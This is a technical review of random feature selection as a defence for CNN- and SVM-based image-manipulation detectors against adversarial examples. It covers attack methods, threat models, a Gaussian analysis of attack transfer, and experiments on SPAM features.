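# Classifiers trained on random subsets of a frozen CNN's features as a defence against adversarial examples

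## How the defence works and which attackers it is meant to stop

Random deep feature selection (RDFS) is a defence for image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The defender takes a trained neural network, keeps most of it unchanged, and trains a small new classifier on a random subset of its features. Only the defender knows which features were selected. Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) named the method in *Effectiveness of Random Deep Feature Selection for Securing Image Manipulation Detectors*. They work in image forensics, where a classifier has to detect whether someone has resized, filtered or otherwise edited a picture, and where the person who edited it may want to hide the edits.

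The defence is meant to make attacks built against the original network fail against the new classifier. The new classifier is usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary images because it uses fewer features.

### From pixels to a decision

A convolutional neural network (CNN) takes an image as a grid of numbers. Its first layer slides a set of small filters, each a table of weights, across the grid and computes the weighted sum of the pixels under the filter at every position. Each filter produces a new grid, with large values where the image matches the filter's pattern. Later layers repeat this on the previous layer's grids, with a simple nonlinear function between layers and pooling steps that shrink the grids. The flatten layer then writes out all the entries of the final grids as one vector of N numbers, called the flatten-layer features or deep features. Barni and colleagues used two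 networks, with N equal to 1,728 and 3,200, which take patches of 64 × 64 pixels as input.

The head turns the features into a decision. In the original network, the head is fully connected. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a nonlinear function and passes the number on. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score.

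A support vector machine (SVM) can do the same job. As Chen, Tondi and colleagues write in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018), an SVM for two classes computes

g(v) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(v, vᵢ) + b

and decides by the sign of g. Here v is the feature vector of the new image. The vᵢ are the support vectors, roughly those training examples that lie nearest the border between the classes, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class of each. Training fixes the numbers αᵢ and b. The kernel k measures how alike two vectors are. With the linear kernel, k(v, vᵢ) = vᵀvᵢ, the border between the classes is flat. The Gaussian kernel, also known as RBF, is k(v, vᵢ) = exp(−γ‖v − vᵢ‖²). It falls off with distance, so the border can curve around groups of examples. The labels in this literature are not always reliable: Barni and colleagues call their SVM linear and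 then report a Gaussian kernel.

### The defence as an algorithm

1. Train a CNN in the ordinary way and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Use a secret key, for instance the seed of a random number generator, to draw K of the N feature positions.
3. Run the training images through the frozen network. For each image keep the K chosen numbers and discard the others.
4. Train a head on those K numbers.
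5. For every new image, run the frozen network, keep the same K positions and apply the head.

In matrix form, the head receives Sv instead of v, where S is a K × N matrix of zeros except for a single 1 in each row, with no two 1s in the same column. Chen and colleagues explain that the defence adds randomness only after feature extraction because the traces that forensic detectors look for are so weak that a completely random choice of feature space would miss them.

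With N = 1,728 and K = 30, there are about 4 × 10⁶⁴ possible subsets, too many for an attacker to guess the right one. But the attacker only needs to find a change to the image that moves its features across the decision boundary for most subsets, and the difficulty of doing so cannot be inferred from the number of subsets.

In the algorithm above, the defender draws one secret subset and keeps it, so the classifier is deterministic. The defender could instead redraw the subset for each input or query. Answers for the same image would then vary, and the defender would need either a stock of heads to choose from or one head that works with any subset. The defender could also train many heads on different subsets and combine their outputs in an ensemble. An ensemble of fifty heads that each use half the features will in practice use every feature, so it hides little.

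### Random subspaces and spam filters

Ho (1998) introduced the ensemble method in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests* to make decision trees more accurate, not for security. Decision trees classify an input by a sequence of tests on its features. Ho trained each tree on a random selection of the features and averaged the outputs. A tree cannot react to a change in features it never received, so the trees generalise differently and tend to make different mistakes. In Ho's example, a dataset of DNA sequences with 180 features, selecting half of them for each tree gave the best or very nearly the best accuracy. Ho expected the method to suit tasks with many redundant features, such as image recognition. The same redundancy allows a defender to discard most of the deep features and still have a usable classifier.

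Some security researchers then randomised a detector's answers near its decision boundary to hinder attackers who probe it with queries. Others randomised the training samples, features or weights of an ensemble of classifiers.

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012) ran an early test with features in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*. They reduced about 250,000 word counts per e-mail to 20 combined features, drew two random subsets of 10, trained a linear spam classifier on each, and had the filter alternate between the two at random. They then computed the most damaging shift a spammer could apply to the features, with a penalty on large shifts, separately for a classifier with all 20 features and for the alternating pair. Without an attack, the pair classified 96.2% of messages correctly and the full classifier 98.4%. Under attack, accuracy fell to 86.8% for the pair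 and 66.1% for the full classifier.

The experiment is small, and Colbaugh and colleagues call it preliminary. It used 2,000 e-mails and one pair of subsets, and the spammer in their model adds the same shift to every message instead of tailoring the shift to each one. The test is fair in one respect, though, because they computed an attack for the randomised defence instead of just reusing the one made for the full classifier.

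In 2018, Chen and colleagues used the random selection as a secret key, with one fixed subset of handcrafted image features. Barni and colleagues applied the idea to CNN features a year later.

### How the attacks work

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network mislabel the image. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, the classifier still got 51% right after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made the digits hard for a person to read. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

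Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples work because deep networks behave linearly enough for many small pixel changes to add up. If a model scores an input x by the weighted sum wᵀx, moving each of the n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. This shift can be large even when ε is small, because n is large. RDFS drops features at the flatten layer, which doesn't reduce the number of pixels an attacker can change.

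This reasoning leads directly to their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The loss J grows as the network's output for image x moves away from the correct label y, and θ stands for the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by ε in that direction.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) refines FGSM by replacing its single large step with many small ones. This attack, iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), recomputes the gradient at each step and clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. The version in Barni and colleagues' tests stops as soon as the original network misclassifies the image, takes at most ten steps, and keeps the step size that distorts the image least.

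Projected gradient descent (PGD) has almost the same update rule. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) fix a set of allowed changes, such as all those that move no pixel by more than ε, and search it for the change with the highest loss. Each step follows the sign of the gradient and then projects the result back into the set. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and always ended at similar loss values, so they think an attacker who relies on gradients will hardly do better than PGD.

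The remaining attacks look for the smallest change that works. Szegedy and colleagues choose a wrong label l and minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) over the change r to the image x, keeping the pixels in their valid range and searching for a suitable constant c. The attack is known as L-BFGS, after the optimisation routine they use. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner refined the approach in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their attack has three versions, which minimise the Euclidean length of the change (L2), its largest single entry (L∞) or the number of pixels changed (L0). It finds better adversarial examples than the earlier methods, and it defeated defensive distillation, a defence that the older attacks had failed to break.

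Forensic studies usually state the size of a change as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

in decibels, where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. A higher value means a fainter change. At 40 dB the pixels differ by about 2.5 grey levels in the root-mean-square sense. At 60 dB the difference is a quarter of a level, as if the attacker had altered one pixel in fifteen by a single level. The attacked images of Barni and colleagues averaged between 40 and 70 dB, often above 60.

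An attacker who looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification stops just past the attacked network's decision boundary. Another classifier head has a different boundary, so a minimal attack can fail against it even if that head was not meant as a defence.

### Four attackers

The least informed attacker does not know that a defence exists. This attacker has a full copy of the original network, builds an adversarial example against it and submits the result. Barni and colleagues test only this case. The key does not need to be secret here, and the defender could publish the K positions without changing the outcome, because the attacker never looks for them. The defence works against this attacker because the new head differs from the old one, and random selection is only one way to make it differ. In some of their tests, Barni and colleagues retrained the head on all N features,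 with part of the original training data, and that alone was enough to stop the attack.

A secret key is meant to stop an attacker who knows the method but not the subset. Chen and colleagues assume such an attacker, who also knows the type of detector, the full list of features and the training data. This attacker can attack the full-feature classifier and hope that the attack transfers to the actual head. They can also train many heads on subsets they draw themselves and attack the average output, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT), or ignore the heads and distort the frozen network's features as a whole. All three approaches are less direct than attacking the actual head, but only experiments can show whether they are much less effective.

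Chen and colleagues exclude attackers who can query the classifier, and a toy example shows why they had to. Suppose a classifier has N yes-or-no features and accepts an input only if every feature in a secret subset of size N/2 equals 1. A random probe is accepted with probability 1/2^(N/2), the figure that *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) gives for randomly selected models of this kind. Secrecy contributes nothing to this figure, which would be the same for a published subset of the same size. An attacker can do better than random probing by starting from one accepted input with every feature at 1 and setting a single feature to 0 at a time. This finds the whole subset in N queries, because each rejection reveals one member. Image features are harder to probe because the attacker changes pixels and cannot change one feature alone, but each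 answer still reveals a little about a fixed subset. If the subset is redrawn, there is no fixed secret to recover, although with enough queries the attacker can learn how the classifier behaves on average.

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach* compares a single linear SVM with an ensemble of 50, each trained on a random half of the features, across five datasets. The attacker submits probes and learns only whether the system accepts them. Nearly the same share of attack samples got through in both cases, with an average difference of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that RDFS may also be vulnerable to such queries, but the experiment did not test RDFS itself. Its attacker had an easier task than a forger, because any accepted input would do, while a forger has to preserve a particular picture. Its defence was also an ensemble rather than a single secret subset.

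Finally, an attacker may know everything, including the K positions and the weights of the head. The frozen network and the head then form one differentiable function, and the attacker can run PGD on it as on any other network. Since this attacker has the key, the attack can fail only because the new classifier is harder to fool.

A secret key can therefore affect two of these attackers: one who knows the method but not the subset, and one who sends queries but has not yet learned enough from the answers.

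### Failed transfer and low sensitivity

An adversarial example transfers if it was made for one model and also fools another. A model is not necessarily robust just because examples made for another model fail to fool it, as Szegedy and colleagues' first experiments show. They trained several classifiers on handwritten digits, including one network with two hidden layers of 100 units and one with two layers of 200. Adversarial examples made for the smaller network caused the larger one to err on only 6.6% of images. Yet the larger network was almost as easy to fool as the smaller one when attacked directly. Examples made for the larger network caused it to err on all images, with an average distortion of 0.065, compared with 0.058 for the smaller network.

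The relation between the two quantities is a simple inequality. Let A_transfer be the share of images that the new classifier still gets right after an attack built on the original network. Let A_worst be the share that it gets right whatever allowed change the attacker makes. As long as the transferred attack is itself an allowed change,

A_worst ≤ A_transfer.

If A_transfer is low, A_worst is low too, because it cannot exceed A_transfer. If A_transfer is high, A_worst could still be anywhere from zero up to that value. Mądry and colleagues define robustness by the worst case, as the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can produce, averaged over images. Even their network for small colour photographs, which they trained to resist attack, was 64% accurate on transferred examples and 46% accurate on examples made by attacking it directly.

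Blocking transfer is still useful when, for example, the people trying to fool a forensic detector can practise only on the original network. In that case, A_transfer is the figure that matters to the detector's owner. But A_transfer depends on what the attacker knows and can change suddenly if the key leaks, whereas A_worst is a property of the classifier itself. A head trained on 30 features might be more or less sensitive than the one it replaces, and failed attacks from the original network cannot show which, however many there are.

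## A Gaussian model of the trade-off between accuracy and security

Chen and colleagues present a mathematical model of their defence in which the detector's accuracy and the attacker's success rate depend on the same few quantities. The model can be used to calculate how both change as the defender keeps fewer features. It can also be used to calculate the result for an attacker who knows which features were kept, though Chen and colleagues did not work out that case.

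### Two classes and two detectors

The model represents each image as a vector v of n features. Manipulated images follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean u, and original images follow one with mean −u. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each feature and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Assuming opposite means does not restrict the model, because shifting the features can always make the means opposite, but assuming a shared covariance does.

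If both classes are equally common, the most accurate detector is linear. It computes

ρ = wᵀv, with w = Σ⁻¹u,

and labels the image manipulated if ρ > 0. When the features are independent with equal variances, each weight is proportional to the feature's mean. Otherwise Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to features that vary little and adjusts for what correlated features have in common.

For manipulated images, ρ is normally distributed, and its mean and variance both equal uᵀΣ⁻¹u. The mean therefore lies

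z = √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

standard deviations from the decision boundary at zero. The detector errs with probability Φ(−z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At z = 4, it makes about three errors in 100,000 images.

The defender now keeps k features. The reduced detector receives v_r = Sv, where S is the selection matrix, so its features have mean u_r = Su and covariance Σ_r = SΣSᵀ. Its best weights are a = Σ_r⁻¹u_r. The same calculation as before gives

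z_r = √η · z, with η = (u_rᵀΣ_r⁻¹u_r) / (uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

The factor η is at most 1 and measures how much of the evidence survives the selection. If η is one quarter, z halves.

### The attack on the full detector

The attacker wants a manipulated image to pass as an original. Not having the subset, this attacker works against the full detector and takes the shortest route to its boundary, which runs along w:

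v* = v − α · (wᵀv / ‖w‖²) · w

At α = 1 the attacked vector lies on the boundary. A larger α moves it further into the region of original images but also changes it more. The full detector's score becomes (1 − α)ρ, so any α above 1 turns a positive score negative.

The reduced detector's score after the same attack is

ρ_r* = aᵀv_r − θ · wᵀv, with θ = α · aᵀSw / ‖w‖².

Here θ measures how much of the attack reaches the reduced detector. Let x stand for uᵀΣ⁻¹u and y for u_rᵀΣ_r⁻¹u_r. The terms aᵀv_r and wᵀv have means y and x, variances y and x, and covariance y. The attacked score therefore has mean y − θx and variance y + θ²x − 2θy. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation and using η = y/x gives

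z_att = z · (η − θ) / √(η + θ² − 2ηθ).

The attack succeeds with probability Φ(−z_att). If z_att is negative, it works more often than not.

The formula is approximate because it applies the attack to every manipulated image, including the few that the full detector already mistakes for originals. A real attacker would leave those images alone, since attacking them would make the detector classify them correctly. Chen and colleagues accept the error because such images are rare when z is much larger than 1.

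### Independent features

With independent features of equal variance, θ equals αη and the formula becomes

z_att = z · (1 − α) / √(1/η + α² − 2α).

If all features also have the same mean, η is k/n. The table gives the results for n = 300 and z = 4, the values that Chen and colleagues use for their plots.

| Features kept (k) | Error without attack | Attack success at α = 1.2 | Attack success at α = 2 |
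|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 56% | 77% |
| 30 | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 71% | 99.0% |
| 150 | 0.2% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 0.003% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Dropping half the features barely reduces accuracy and stops about a fifth of the weaker attacks, but hardly any of the stronger ones. With 30 features, the detector stops 40% of the weaker attacks and misclassifies one ordinary image in ten.

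For α of at least 1, the success rate is never below 50%. The expression under the root equals (1/η − 1) + (α − 1)², which is positive whenever the defender drops any features. Since the numerator is zero or negative, z_att cannot be positive, and Φ(−z_att) is at least one half. The factor 1/√(1/η + α² − 2α) decreases as η falls, although Chen and colleagues write that it increases. This decrease is why the success rate falls towards 50% when k is small. With so few features, the detector is also little better than chance on unattacked images, and with a single feature it errs on 41% of them.

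At α = 1 the success rate is exactly 50% for every k below n. Dropping even one of 300 features makes half of these attacks fail, because any boundary other than the full detector's has about half of them on each side. A modestly larger perturbation removes most of this protection when k is large.

At α = 2, the success rate equals one minus the clean error. The attack then reflects each feature vector across the full detector's boundary, and the reflected features of manipulated images have exactly the same distribution as those of the originals, so no classifier could tell the two apart, whichever features it used and even if the key stayed secret.

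### Why correlated features do better

Chen and colleagues then simulated correlated features by drawing random variances and randomly rotating the resulting covariance matrix. They kept n = 300 and gave all features the same mean. They repeated the simulation several hundred times with new matrices and new subsets, at an average z of just under 5.

The attack's success rate now fell quickly as k decreased, to well below the level for independent features. At very small k it rose again towards 50%, because the detector could no longer separate the classes even without an attack. Raising α from 1.2 to 2 made little difference.

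Chen and colleagues give two reasons why an attack on the full detector may fail against the reduced one. The first is a scale mismatch. The attacker chose the length of the step to reach the full detector's boundary, and the part of the step that falls on the k selected features may be too short to cross the reduced detector's boundary. The second, and more important, is an angle mismatch. The shortest way across the reduced detector's boundary runs along Σ_r⁻¹Su, while the attack, restricted to the selected features, runs along SΣ⁻¹u. These directions coincide when the features are independent and have equal variance, but they differ when the features are correlated, because inverting the covariance matrix before dropping features gives a different result from inverting it afterwards.

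An example calculated from the model has three features, with means 1, 1 and 2 for manipulated images and variance 1 each. The first and third have a correlation of 0.8, and the second is independent of both. The full detector's weights are −1.67, 1 and 3.33. The first weight is negative, even though manipulated images have higher values of that feature on average, because subtracting the first feature cancels noise in the third. The attack therefore raises the first feature to lower the full detector's score.

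Suppose the defender keeps only the first two features. The reduced detector weights them equally, and the attack raises the first by more than it lowers the second. The detector misses 7.9% of manipulated images without an attack, 6.3% at α = 1 and 5.1% at α = 2, so the attack makes detection slightly easier, more so as it gets stronger.

Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 random pairs of covariance matrix and subset and measured the angle for each. When the features were normalised and k was small, the two directions were almost perpendicular. A longer step in such a direction brings the attacker hardly any closer to the boundary.

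Experiments on trained classifiers also suggest that the angle matters. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared attacks on different models that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. The more closely the models' gradients aligned, the more similar the attacks made for them were. For a linear detector, the gradient is the weight vector. But alignment measured transfer only in relative terms, because success also depends on the size of the target's gradients, which corresponds to the scale in Chen and colleagues' analysis.

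### A different route for the same attacker

The low success rates depend on the attacker taking the shortest route to the full detector's boundary. The attacker could instead move along the line between the two class means:

v* = v − α · (wᵀv / wᵀu) · u

This attack also reaches the full detector's boundary at α = 1. Substituting it into the reduced detector's score gives θ = αη for *every* covariance matrix, so the formula for independent features applies again and the success rate is at least 50%. This happens because the attack shifts each feature in proportion to the difference between the classes, so every subset of features also shifts in the right direction.

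In the three-feature example, the success rate at α = 2 rises from 5.1% to 92%, and the change to the features is 1.6 times as long. The attacker does not need to know the subset, only the class means and covariance, which the attacker can estimate from the training data that Chen and colleagues allow. They did not consider this attack, so their simulations measure how the defence performs against the shortest attack on the full detector, not against the best attack available without the key.

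*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for linear classifiers in general. Many directions that fool one classifier do not fool another, but an attacker can construct directions that fool both with high probability. To do this, the attacker uses the linear SVM that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

### Normalised features and random projections

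Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often when all features had similar variances than when the features were rescaled to have very different variances. A defender can equalise the variances by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, so they recommend normalised features as more secure. They attribute the gain to the larger angle mismatch. With unequal variances the angle is smaller, probably because the features that vary least dominate the weights of both detectors, which pulls the two directions together.

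In the model, though, normalising a given set of features changes no decision. The optimal weights adjust to the new units, so both the full and the reduced detector give every image the same score as before. Normalisation does change the attack, because the shortest route in normalised units differs from the shortest route in the original units. An attacker who knows this can undo the normalisation and compute the attack in whichever units make it transfer better. For other classifiers, such as an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, normalisation does change the decisions, so it could have a real benefit there.

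The defender could use random projections instead of selecting features. Each row of S then contains random numbers, scaled so that the row has length one, and each of the k new features is a weighted sum of all n old ones. Chen and colleagues found no particular difference between the two methods in their simulations, with or without correlation. They prefer selection because the detector then has to compute only the features it uses. With a CNN this advantage mostly disappears, since the frozen network has to run anyway.

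The equal performance depends partly on the simulation's setup. All features had the same mean, so every subset of a given size contained the same share of the difference between the classes. The paper reports very similar results for randomly generated means, but these also spread the difference over many features. If only three of 300 independent features distinguished the classes, 73% of subsets of size 30 would contain none of them, and a detector trained on such a subset could only guess. A random projection would retain a little of all three.

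Lim and Durrant (2017), in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction in Linear Time*, made this condition precise. They asked how many features a random subset needs in order to preserve the distances between M data points, up to a relative error ε in the squared distances and with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Their sufficient condition is

k ≥ (c² / 2ε²) · ln(M² / δ).

The constant c is the ratio of a vector's largest squared entry to its average squared entry. It is 1 if all entries have the same size and n, the number of entries, if only one is nonzero. For random projections, a small fixed number replaces c². Lim and Durrant measured values of c between 2.2 and 9.7 for 23 photographs, and between 56 and 71 for a sparse dataset from drug discovery. Random selection is therefore a good substitute for random projection when the information is spread evenly across the features, but not when a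 few features hold most of it.

### An attacker who knows the subset

So far the attacker has aimed at the full detector. The same model also gives the distance that an attacker who knows the subset has to move. The figures below are calculated from the model, and Chen and colleagues do not report them.

The distance from the mean of the manipulated images to the full detector's boundary is

d = uᵀΣ⁻¹u / ‖Σ⁻¹u‖.

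For the reduced detector, u_r and Σ_r replace u and Σ. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the distance is the length of the mean vector. If their means are also equal, keeping k of the n features multiplies the distance by √(k/n). Keeping 150 of 300 features leaves 71% of the distance, and keeping 30 leaves 32%.

At z = 4 and a variance of 1 per feature, the distance falls from 4 to 1.26 when the defender keeps 30 of the 300 features. An attacker who may change the feature vector by a length of 1.26 then fools the reduced detector on half of the manipulated images, but the full detector on only 0.3%. In this setting, the defence makes the classifier easier to fool once the key leaks, because the attacker can concentrate the whole change on the 30 features instead of spreading it over 300.

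When features are correlated, dropping some of them can increase the distance to the boundary. Take two features with means 1 and 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The second feature is useless alone, but it lets the full detector subtract most of the noise in the first. The full detector misclassifies 1.1% of images, and the distance to its boundary is 0.74. If the defender keeps only the first feature, the distance rises to 1 and the error to 15.9%. If the random draw selects only the second feature, the detector does no better than chance.

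Even in the favourable draw, a longer average distance does not guarantee better accuracy under attack. The full detector's scores are more tightly grouped, so fewer manipulated images lie close to its boundary. If the attacker may change the features by a length of 0.3, the attack succeeds on 9% of manipulated images against the full detector and on 24% against the reduced one. Above a length of 0.62, the attack succeeds more often against the full detector. At a length of 1, it succeeds on 79% of manipulated images against the full detector and on 50% against the reduced one.

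*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) shows more generally that two Gaussian problems with the same z, and so the same clean error, can differ greatly in difficulty under attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains the difference with the same two-class model. The attack is limited in Euclidean distance, but the classifier's response depends on Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to how much the data vary in that direction. A small change in a direction where the data vary little can therefore change the decision. For a fixed total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in all directions.

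In the two-feature example, the full detector uses the first feature minus 0.9 times the second, a combination with a variance of only 0.19. This low variance makes the detector both accurate and easy to attack, and dropping the second feature removes the combination. Experiments in which the attacker knows the subset are needed to determine whether a random subset of real features behaves like this example or like the independent case.

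### Where the model departs from a CNN

Deep features are not Gaussian. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that sets every negative number to zero. As *Understanding the Distributions of Aggregation Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out, this moves the probability of all negative values onto the single value zero, and no Gaussian distribution has such a spike.

The larger values do not follow a bell curve either. Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, examined three CNNs on four image datasets. After the first layer, Gaussian distributions fitted the features very poorly, and distributions with longer tails fitted much better. Pairs of features were nearly uncorrelated at ordinary values but tended to be very large at the same time. A covariance matrix cannot describe this pattern because it has only one number for each pair. Removing the large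 values destroyed the networks' accuracy, while removing the small ones did little harm, so the large values contained most of the information about the class. A random subset could miss the few strong features that identify a particular image, or still contain enough of them because several are usually strong together. The factor η cannot capture this because it is the same for all images.

The shared covariance is doubtful as well. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examines a method that detects unfamiliar inputs by modelling deep features as Gaussian, with one covariance matrix for all classes. The lengths of the real feature vectors varied strongly between and within classes, and samples from the fitted Gaussians did not reproduce this variation. These studies used object-recognition networks, so forensic networks may differ in the details.

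The model's second departure is its linear detector. The heads that Barni and colleagues use can have curved boundaries, and the shortest route across a curved boundary depends on the image, so a given subset has no single angle mismatch. A linear model was already too simple for Chen and colleagues' own image detectors, because a linear SVM separated the classes poorly with fewer than 100 to 200 features.

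Finally, the model's attacker changes the features directly, while an attacker facing a CNN changes pixels. A small pixel change δ moves the features by Jδ, where the matrix J records how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. The smallest pixel change that crosses a linear boundary with weights w then moves the features along JJᵀw instead of w. This direction may align better or worse with the reduced detector's weights than the model predicts. Some feature vectors also correspond to no image, which is why Chen and colleagues consider an attack in feature space more favourable to the attacker. For the same reason, an attacker might be unable to move the features exactly along the line between the class means.

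The attack strength α has no reliable counterpart for a CNN either. Barni and colleagues note that neither a larger distortion of the image nor a higher score for the wrong class necessarily makes an attack stronger against other classifiers, because the decision boundaries are complex. They suggest regularising the features while training the original CNN to bring it closer to the theory, but they did not test this.

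## SVMs on random subsets of handcrafted image features

Chen and colleagues also tested random feature selection on real photographs. Their detectors have curved boundaries, and some attacks change pixels instead of features, so they avoid two of the Gaussian model's simplifications. The detectors use up to 686 handcrafted features, and the attacker knows everything except which features the defender kept.

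### Two kinds of editing and 686 features

The detectors must recognise two kinds of editing. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes noise and mostly preserves edges. Chen and colleagues used windows of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels. Adaptive histogram equalization raises the contrast in each region of an image by spreading out the grey levels that are common there. Chen and colleagues used a version that limits the increase so that noise in flat areas doesn't become too strong. Each of the three window sizes has its own detector, and so does the equalization.

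Both kinds of editing change how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, and SPAM features (short for subtractive pixel adjacency matrix) measure these relations. Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010), in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, developed them to detect messages that someone has hidden in an image. The computation has four steps:

1. Subtract from each pixel its neighbour in one direction, and repeat this for all eight directions (left, right, up, down and the four diagonals).
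2. Replace every difference above 3 with 3 and every difference below −3 with −3, which leaves seven possible values.
3. In each direction, go through all runs of three consecutive differences and record how often each of the 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations occurs.
4. Average these frequencies over the four horizontal and vertical directions, and separately over the four diagonal ones. This gives 2 × 343 = 686 features.

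For example, four neighbouring pixels with grey levels 100, 102, 101 and 101 have the differences −2, 1 and 0, so they add one to the count for that combination. Median filtering makes neighbouring pixels equal more often because their windows overlap, so combinations with several zeros become more common. The features are correlated because each difference belongs to up to three overlapping runs and a rise in one frequency has to lower others.

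### Accuracy without an attack

Chen and colleagues used an existing subset of 2,000 photographs from RAISE, a collection of 8,156 raw images. The subset has the same mix of categories as the full collection, such as landscapes, people and buildings. They shrank the images by a factor of four, converted them to greyscale, and used 1,400 for training and 600 for testing. They trained each detector on the original and a manipulated version of every training photograph, for a total of 2,800 examples.

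An SVM with a Gaussian kernel, using all 686 features, classified every test image correctly for all four manipulations. Only 59 to 71 training examples became support vectors. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the SVMs did not overfit, because removing any other example would leave the detector unchanged.

They then trained detectors on k random features, for 13 values of k from 1 to 686, with 100 random subsets for each value. Accuracy fell little as k decreased. With 20 features, the detectors missed 1.3% of the equalized images and none of the images filtered with the 3 × 3 window, and false alarms stayed near zero even with 10 features. Detectors using a single random feature were still correct about 80% of the time for equalization and 70% for the 3 × 3 filter. In the Gaussian model with 300 equally informative features, a detector using one feature was correct only 59% of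 the time.

These results depend on the curved boundary. A linear SVM needs at least 100 to 200 features, so it cannot use the small subsets that hinder the attacker most. Chen and colleagues do not explain this limit, but the variety of photographs is a likely cause. Suppose a combination of differences is rare in smooth originals, common in textured originals, and in between in filtered images. No single threshold on that feature separates filtered images from originals, but a Gaussian kernel can enclose the middle range. With several hundred features, a linear SVM can use some of them to correct for texture, but a small random subset may not contain the ones it needs.

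### Fooling the full detector

In both attacks, the attacker trains an SVM on all 686 features with the defender's own training images and tries to get past that. The first attack changes the feature vector directly. The SVM's score g(v) is positive for manipulated images, and Chen and colleagues convert it into a number p(v) between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at the decision boundary. The attacker looks for the closest vector v′ to the original v that satisfies

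p(v′) ≤ ε.

At ε = 0.5, the attack stops at the boundary. Smaller values, such as 0.3 and 0.1, take the vector deeper into the region of original images, much as a larger α does in the Gaussian model.

The search follows the gradient of the score downhill. For a Gaussian kernel, the gradient is

∇g(v) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖v − vᵢ‖²)(v − vᵢ).

Each support vector contributes one term to the SVM's decision function, and distant ones contribute almost nothing. A step that lowers the function's value moves the image's feature vector away from manipulated examples and towards originals. The attack fooled the full detectors on every test image, although they had made no mistakes without it. *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, 2019) describes one weakness that attackers can exploit in such detectors. A two-class SVM also has to assign a class to regions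 of feature space that contain no training images, and an attacker can often reach such a region with a small change.

At ε = 0.5, the change to the feature vector was about 5% of the vector's length for equalization and 11 to 12% for median filtering. At ε = 0.1, the changes were about 6% and 15%, respectively.

The second attack changes pixels, as a real forger would have to. Ordinary gradient descent does not work here because the relation between pixels and SPAM features is complicated and pixel values must remain whole numbers. The attack, from *A gradient-based pixel-domain attack against SVM detection of global image manipulations* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2017), estimates how the SVM's output responds to pixel changes and then alters a fraction of the pixels, 20% per iteration in these tests. It also fooled the full detectors on every image.

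In the 2017 tests, the pixel attack on SVMs using SPAM features still worked when attacker and defender trained on different datasets. In the CNN experiments of Barni and colleagues, by contrast, retraining the head was sometimes enough to stop attacks. The 2018 experiments use the same training images on both sides, so the attack can fail only because the defender dropped features and refitted the SVM to the rest.

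### Attacks on the features

Chen and colleagues tested each attacked feature vector on the detectors that used random subsets of the features. The attacker's success rate, which is the missed detection rate under attack, was much lower for small subsets than for the full detector. When the attack stopped at the decision boundary, this rate fell even at fairly large subset sizes k. Stronger attacks kept working until k was smaller.

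The detectors for the 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 median filters needed smaller subsets than the 3 × 3 detector to resist the attack, even though a larger window changes an image more and should make the manipulation easier to detect. Chen and colleagues explain that with a larger window, the two classes are very far apart compared with the variation within each. The attack has to cover this whole distance, so it matters less that its step length suits the full detector rather than the reduced one.

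These results are for raw features. When Chen and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation in the training set, the defence became much more effective. For equalization, the attacker's success rate dropped sharply once k fell below about 600 at ε = 0.5, 500 at ε = 0.3 and 400 at ε = 0.1. Even against the strongest of these attacks, the defender could keep more than half of the features.

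For the 3 × 3 median filter, the normalised detector resisted attack even better. Chen and colleagues tested only ε = 0.5 and 0.45, because reaching 0.45 already took many iterations and changed the feature vector by about 62% of its length. For equalization at ε = 0.1, the change was about 42%, compared with 6% for raw features. Dividing by the standard deviations changes the units of length, so these percentages do not show that the attacker has to damage the image more. A small change to a rare combination of differences hardly affects the length of the raw vector but can considerably affect that of the normalised vector.

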